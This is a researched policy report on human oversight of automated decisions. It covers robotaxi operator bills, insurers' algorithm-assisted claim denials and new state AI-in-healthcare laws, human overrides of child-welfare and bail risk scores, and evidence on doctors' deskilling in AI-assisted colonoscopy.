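Several laws proposed in 2025 would set a staffing minimum by requiring a human operator in autonomous vehicles. California's Assembly Bill 33 would bar autonomous vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a human safety operator on board. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two earlier bills, in 2023 and 2024, that required a trained operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement for robotaxis. In Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act would instead let autonomous trucks cross state lines with nobody inside.

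The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck and delivery drivers, have campaigned for human operators. They argue that software fails in ways its makers don't foresee, that a loaded truck can kill many people when this happens, and that a trained driver can take control or deal with the aftermath. They also want to protect their members' jobs. Developers reply that human error causes many crashes, so keeping a driver gives up some of automation's safety benefit and most of its savings. Newsom opposed the 2023 bill, arguing that state regulators already had the authority they needed.

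The Tempe crash supports the union's point about unforeseen failures, but Uber's car would have complied with a law that only required an operator to be present. The changes Uber made afterwards suggest that such a law would also need to require measures such as a second person during testing, limits on time at the wheel and real-time checks that the driver is watching. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and show how they would manage the risk of inattentive operators. It did not ask for a permanent operator requirement.

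Regulators can also use permits to keep a person on board until a company shows that its system is ready. According to Motorhead, Waymo and Zoox are allowed to sell driverless rides in California, but Tesla is not. A permanent requirement is hard to justify on safety grounds for robotaxis with a record like Waymo's. The question is more open for heavy trucks, which take much longer to stop and drive mostly on freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out.

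## Insurance doctors who must sign AI-assisted denials

The robotaxi bills would put a person in the vehicle, and health insurance shows how a similar rule can work in practice. Years before they passed laws about AI, many US states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents seen by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

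### How an insurer turns down a claim

Some treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing them. For others, the insurer reviews the claim after the treatment. At either point, the insurer can refuse to pay because it judges the treatment medically unnecessary, and many states allow only a doctor to make that judgement.

Typically a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides it. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise. Before the nurse or doctor sees the claim, an algorithm can approve simple requests, flag doubtful ones or predict how much care a patient will need. The doctor still signs the denial, but may see little beyond the software's conclusion.

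Former executives said that processing a denial with a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many of its cheaper claims. The rule requiring a doctor therefore protected patients largely through its cost rather than through medical judgement, because Cigna would save little by refusing a $350 blood test. It also meant that Cigna paid for some tests that patients didn't need.

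### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna removed most of that cost with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had recruited in 2010 to find savings, led the team that created it. The team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial. A medical director then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took about ten seconds.

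At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient. He also argued that everyone benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

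Cigna disputes this account. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reported that when members brought a class action in California, Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding.

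Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, also matches codes automatically, which is a reasonable way to catch billing mistakes, but its system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told one patient, Nick van Terheyden, that his vitamin D test was "not medically necessary", even though it had confirmed a deficiency. An internal presentation from 2014 is also evidence against the idea that PxDx existed to speed up payments. Cigna had been paying for a certain nerve test without review, and it estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

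Doctors who sign without reading don't correct errors, so Cigna's denials were only as accurate as its list. The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that the doctors were not reviewing cases, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Even a doctor who reads the file may have reasons to agree with the software. UnitedHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to project how many days of nursing or rehabilitation patients will need after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average stay, staff could allow one patient more time only by giving others less.

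UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Patients and their heirs are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The surviving claims rest on the company's own restriction on replacing people. Its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say software made them instead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the doctors and care coordinators who made recommendations about this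 care. Those records could show whether UnitedHealth penalized employees for disagreeing with the software.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and its maker, naviHealth. The increase is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that errors doubled. UnitedHealth may have been approving too much care before, and naviHealth may have changed other procedures too.

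No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgement. A May 2026 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs another month for expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, so a trial could come later.

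The two cases support the claim that reserving a decision for doctors can keep them in their jobs without giving them time to review anything. They provide less evidence about pay. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, but ProPublica's 2023 article doesn't report whether the scores affected anyone's salary. At UnitedHealth, the evidence about pay is still in the records that the court ordered the company to produce.

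### What successful appeals reveal about errors

As with YouTube's removals, the success rate of appeals is little guide to the cases that nobody appealed, though critics of insurers often cite it. According to PBS News Hour, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. Even if 90% of those appeals had succeeded, they would amount to only 0.18% of all denials.

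An appeal can also succeed when the original decision was reasonable. The patient's doctor may send records the insurer had never seen, or the insurer may give in because the dispute costs more than the treatment.

A denial can also be wrong even if the patient's appeal fails. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal because a second Cigna doctor found no earlier record of a vitamin D deficiency, although Van Terheyden could hardly have had such a record without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered the case individually and still got it wrong, so more time per case would not prevent every error. Appeals also can't show how often insurers pay for care that patients don't need, because nobody appeals an approval.

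### What the new laws ask of the doctor

Several states have responded with laws about AI in medical decisions. Four of them show how much the wording varies.

| | California SB 1120 | Texas SB 815 | Washington SB 5395 | California AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| Covers | Insurers | Insurers' reviewers | Prior authorisation by insurers | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
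| Must a licensed person decide? | Yes | Left to other Texas law | Yes, for medical denials | Yes, where the task already requires a licence |
| Must that person use independent judgement? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Must keep the ability to |
| Must that person consider the patient's history? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of the four sets a minimum time for review or protects a doctor who disagrees with the software. They also don't mention a signature, because they regulate who makes the decision.

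SB 1120 lets AI support an insurer's review but not make the final decision to deny, delay or modify care, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. Washington's law uses similar but more detailed language. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), whoever denies a request must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also tell the patient that reviewer's credentials and specialty.

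Signing fifty denials in ten seconds would clearly break Washington's rule. But the rule covers only requests made before treatment, so it would not apply to a system like PxDx, which is used to deny payment afterwards. The rule also sets deadlines but no minimum review time. Insurers must answer a standard electronic request within three days and an urgent one within one day, so a doctor with too many cases is under legal pressure to work faster but not to read more carefully. Washington lets software approve requests without a person, which leaves doctors more time for possible denials. That makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

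Texas puts the strictest limit on the software. *S.B. No. 815* bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", except for administrative support and fraud detection. An earlier draft would also have barred software from suggesting a denial or helping to make one. Because legislators dropped those words, an insurer can argue that its software may still recommend denials to a doctor. It would be harder to defend a doctor signing those recommendations in bulk, since the software would arguably have made the decisions at least partly. But the new section doesn't require the doctor to read anything.

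Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer to regulating the review itself. Anyone who denies prior authorisation on medical grounds must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). This will be difficult to enforce, because a doctor who always agrees with the software may be deferring to it or may have judged each case and found the software right. The same ambiguity arises when staff at public agencies rarely overrule risk scores.

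### Whether a doctor can safely disagree

AB 1979 covers care rather than insurance, and California's legislature weakened it. In April 2026 the bill required hospitals and clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on AI output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final version requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). A hospital whose doctors accepted every AI recommendation could still comply. The law is stricter about replacement, since it forbids using AI to independently perform any clinical task that legally requires a licence.

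A separate bill, AB 2575, would have required hospitals to tell clinicians that they may override the AI when their judgement or the standard of care calls for it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). It would also have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding it. Finally, the bill would have limited the use of a clinician's failure to override the AI as a defence against liability, which might have kept some clinicians out of Elish's moral crumple zone.

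Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. His message didn't discuss the liability provision. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that he signed only some of the eight AI bills that unions had pushed for.

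Newsom's objection has some merit, because deciding whether a hospital punished a nurse for a justified override could require deciding whether the override was good medicine. A state could avoid this problem with a narrower rule, such as a ban on targets for how often staff agree with the software or how fast they approve its denials. An official with no medical training could enforce that ban by reading a performance scorecard.

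### Medicare's pilot and the missing comparison

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began a six-year test of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

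Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse more requests, though the quality adjustment may offset it. The savings don't show whether the pilot is working, because a wrongful refusal saves as much money as a justified one.

Nobody appears to have published denial or appeal rates from before and after any of the four state laws, so we don't know whether the laws have reduced errors. Only SB 1120 has been in force for more than a year, and AB 1979 has not yet taken effect.

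Washington may be the first state to provide useful figures. Its larger insurers had to report by 1 October 2026 what percentage of their 2025 denials were made with AI's help, and which treatments had the highest share of denials reversed on appeal. The law had not yet taken effect in 2025, so these figures can serve as a baseline for later years. They will not show how many denials were wrong, but the state's insurance commissioner can audit insurers' procedures for using AI and could ask outside doctors to recheck a random sample of denials from before and after the law.

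## Caseworkers and judges who keep the final say over risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen, such as a child's removal from home or a defendant's failure to return to court. Many public agencies show these scores to their staff and let the staff decide. These reviewers usually know things about the case that the score leaves out, unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed denials without opening the patient's file.

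That knowledge has helped more in some places than in others. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not follow many of the scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Clerks in Polish job centres could change the computer's classification of an unemployed person but rarely did. American bail judges, whom no agency can replace with a score, freely depart from the scores, and often make worse decisions when they do.

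### The screening tool in Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator, but state law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. Intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024).

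Screeners can consult a county database with hundreds of items about a family, including past child-welfare cases, arrests and use of mental health services. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated each child's chance of removal from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it didn't. The screener saw only the highest score across both estimates and all the children in the report.

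A removal score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", which the county could decline to investigate only if a supervisor approved. The investigators who visited the family never saw the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the screeners.

### What workers did with the wrong scores

For more than a year, the live tool sometimes read a zero where the database held a real entry. A family with several past cases could therefore appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off.

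De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. If workers had simply followed the scores they saw, reports with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct scores.

Workers did much better than that when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others, so most of the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Workers also investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even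 when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers were less discerning when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat fewer than 34% of the right ones. If the corrected score were always right, the break-even condition would make these overrides worthwhile only if well over a third of the labels were wrong. But a worker can have a good reason not to investigate a family with a correctly high score, such as a recent investigation that found nothing, so this calculation understates the value of the overrides.

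Workers could resist a wrong score without knowing that the tool was broken, because they had the call itself and the original records and gave these more weight than the score. Their judgement protected many children, but it doesn't seem to have led to a quick repair. The fault lasted until December 2017, about 17 months after the launch. The tool displayed a score without the data behind it, so a worker who disagreed couldn't see that the data were missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, though it might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

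They also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of call screening for child abuse, found that the decisions of less experienced workers matched the scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had once screened calls without scores. Child-welfare offices have high turnover, so a county that keeps every screening job may still lose the people best able to question a score.

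### Whether workers or the tool narrowed the racial gap

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of its child welfare reports involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model trained on past records would add to this imbalance, and that the county might one day let the tool decide alone to save money. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, using a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a corrected score of 15 or more.

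| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they used public services and too low if they could pay for private ones. The tool also didn't account for what the caller had alleged. In one case it gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the worker saw no point in investigating. Black families more often have long public records, so workers who corrected for these records narrowed the racial gap even when they weren't thinking about race.

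A narrower gap could still come from worse decisions. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the workers were right 46.5% of the time, and the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, who were looking for immediate danger, such as a home with no food, rather than predicting events over two years. A second report can be a poor sign of danger, since divorcing parents sometimes report each other in retaliation. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, so nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the families that workers left alone against the tool's advice.

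Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to examine whether decisions changed when the county introduced the tool. The gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black and white children fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half.

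Decisions also appear to have become more accurate. After the county adopted the tool, the share of reports in which it declined to investigate and then removed a child within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county, so an independent replication would be valuable.

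The two studies are compatible, since the workers and the tool together produced a smaller racial gap than either did alone. But they differ on the cause. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the workers' freedom to disagree, and warn that defaults such as the mandatory label could discourage useful disagreement. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among the highest scores, where that default usually applied. In that group, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%, and the county missed fewer serious cases. It also investigated more families whose children it did not remove, although some may have received other help. On this evidence, making it somewhat harder to reject the highest scores did more good than harm in Allegheny.

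A randomised experiment elsewhere gives better evidence that scores can help people who still make the final decision. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly gave some child-welfare workers access to a score and withheld it from others. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access also reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, which are a good measure because they don't depend on the agency's decisions. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the finding about race rests on a small group.

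### Polish job centres

Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help each unemployed person could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer and chose from a fixed set of answers. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, according to the digital rights publication GISWatch, and used the total to assign the person one of three profiles.

The first profile was for people who needed little help, the second gave access to the widest range of programmes, and the third closed off most of them. About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) from HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Unemployed people could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, so their main protection against a mistake was a clerk's willingness to correct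 the profile.

Clerks had met the person and could change the profile, but they seldom did. Automation bias, which Green would expect, may be part of the reason. The 2025 study *How Context Matters* argues that research has paid too much attention to such biases. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped how clerks oversaw the system. Lack of time is one plausible example, and another is that clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it.

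As with the insurance doctors, a low rate of changes doesn't prove that clerks approved profiles without thinking. A clerk who wanted a different result could also have chosen slightly different answers during the interview, and this wouldn't be recorded as an override.

### How to count a judge's mistakes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what conditions. Some courts give the judge a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. People can see the judge's mistake when someone who was released commits a crime, but not when someone who was detained would have stayed out of trouble, so a judge who detained everyone would appear to make no mistakes.

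Random assignment avoids part of this problem. Suppose a court gives the judge risk scores for 1,000 randomly chosen people and withholds the scores for another 1,000.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 590 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 130 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Because chance formed the groups, about the same number of people in each would commit a crime if released. With the score, the judge released ten fewer of them, so the judge must have detained ten more. The judge also released 30 more people who stayed out of trouble, and so must have detained 30 fewer of that kind. In total the score prevented 40 mistakes, even though nobody knows which of the detained people were harmless. In general,

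change in mistakes = change in released people who offend − change in released people who don't,

which here is −10 − 30 = −40.

This works for comparing a judge who has a score with one who doesn't. It can't fully show how the score would do alone, because following the score might mean releasing people whom the judge detained, and no one can observe whether they would have reoffended. Researchers can sometimes estimate this by comparing strict and lenient judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 people, of whom 10 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the additional 20 people include 8 who reoffend. So out of every 100 people, the strict judge detains at least 12 who would not have reoffended. The estimate becomes unreliable if the judges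 disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much risk to accept.

### What judges did with the scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which does not always mean jail because some people can pay it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial to develop ways of measuring whether advice from such a score improves a judge's decisions.

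*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in early data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggested that the score's recommendations might be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful, so a judge may be right to ignore recommendations that are too severe.

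The result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such tools have changed bail and sentencing outcomes only slightly, if at all. Many good and bad overrides can cancel out and leave an average effect near zero, so the quality of the overrides should be tested separately.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used differences between judges to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Most of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. This is evidence against the idea that a secure, independent decision maker will generally improve on a score, though it also shows that some people can.

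Overrides can also be unfair. A 2019 working paper by Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. The racial gap in detention grew after the score was introduced, so discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky, although it may have narrowed one in Allegheny.

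Judges have had some success in catching a simpler kind of error, though as in Allegheny, their success depended on the direction of the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

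### Catching a fault and beating a forecast

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. As the break-even condition would lead us to expect, combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

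The Allegheny result is only an apparent exception, because the workers there had a different task from bail judges. The fault hid records that the workers could still read, so they could catch many of the resulting errors by checking the file. A bail judge who overrides a working score is trying to forecast someone's behaviour better than a model based on thousands of past cases, which is much harder. With correct data, the Allegheny tool also beat the workers at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen. Keeping a reviewer is therefore easier to justify as protection against broken or missing data than as a way to improve ordinary predictions.

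The conditions of the work differed as well.

| | Allegheny screeners | Polish clerks | US bail judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | The call and the original records | The interview, though its answers fed the score | The hearing and the case file |
| Time | More than 80 decisions a day across the office | Limited by staff shortages | Often a few minutes per hearing |
| Authority to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Yes | Full |
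| Feedback on results | Almost none | No appeals from the people affected | Only about people they release |

The best explanation for why Allegheny's workers caught so many errors is that they could check the score against records the fault had not affected. A Polish clerk had fewer separate facts to check the profile against, because the software had calculated it from the clerk's own entries. But independent information is not enough, because judges also have it and many of them use it badly.

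Feedback could help people learn which facts matter. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not find out what happened to the families they assessed, except in rare cases of death or near-death, so even with years of experience they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A bail judge may hear about a released person who commits a serious crime but not about a detained person who would have been harmless, so the judge learns to be too strict.

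Time matters partly because reviewers need enough of it to use the information they have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave volunteers 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The volunteers preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses, which reviewers would need to be told about.

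Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that a reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention and the motivation to do the job properly. Job security could strengthen a reviewer's power and motivation, because someone who can't easily lose the job has less to fear from disagreeing. But it doesn't provide access to the original records or information about how past decisions turned out.

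A secure position did not by itself determine how well people reviewed scores. Judges are the most secure of the three groups, since the law reserves the decision for them and they usually serve terms that an employer can't cut short. But the best evidence of people catching wrong scores comes from Allegheny's screeners, who kept the final say because the county chose to leave it with them. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of security, because the jobs, the scores and the kinds of error all differ. A better test would compare secure and insecure staff who use the same score in the same office. Allegheny could also test feedback cheaply by telling a random half of its screeners what investigators found and checking whether their later decisions improved more than those of the other half.

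## Doctors and pilots who stay but practise less

Allegheny's call screeners could question a wrong score partly because they had learned to assess families without a score. A rule that keeps people in their jobs doesn't by itself give them that practice. If software takes over most of a task, the people working with it may lose the ability to do the task alone, which researchers call deskilling. Studies of airline pilots suggest that their skills fade without practice even where the law protects their jobs. Studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies have had conflicting results.

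### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But automation removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice for taking over.

One skill the operator loses is manual control. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a year of only watching the plant run, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. When a reading then looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment.

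Bainbridge discusses mental skills separately. Operators need to know how the process behaves. They learn this by acting and seeing the result, and find it harder to recall if they seldom use it. They also need to know what the process is doing now. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to work this out, but someone who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds.

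An emergency also demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

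In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's findings. Colonoscopy allows a more direct test because doctors perform it both with and without AI.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

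In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system was on for some dates and off for others, so doctors still did some procedures unaided. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided procedures from about three months before the AI was introduced with those from about three months after.

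| | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI arrived | With AI, same later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

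A heavier workload is a serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, since the reason for the procedure is unknown for more than a third of them. Chance may have contributed too, because the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls.

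The right-hand column of the table gives another reason for doubt. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, yet these doctors found them less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference is not statistically significant, but we would expect it if a change in patients or workload had lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead infer that if AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work, trials comparing aided and unaided work exaggerate how much AI helps.

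Even if AI did cause the fall, lost practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors did 648 procedures without AI in the later period, down less than a fifth from the earlier one, and people with decades of experience don't forget a skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on.

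### What later studies found

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

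A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested doctors after taking the AI away. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
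| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The result is reassuring but not conclusive. The estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, and an average over the whole final phase could hide a dip in its first weeks.

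Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would be better explained by a habit of relying on the AI's marks than by a loss of knowledge.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

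A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in procedures without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so other explanations, such as differences in their cancer risk, remain possible. But a steady adenoma rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are finding the most dangerous growths.

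The Polish study is still almost the only direct evidence of medical deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study that showed it directly. There is even less evidence on trainees, who have the most to lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis from the same month, found that none of its trials had tested the doctors later without AI.

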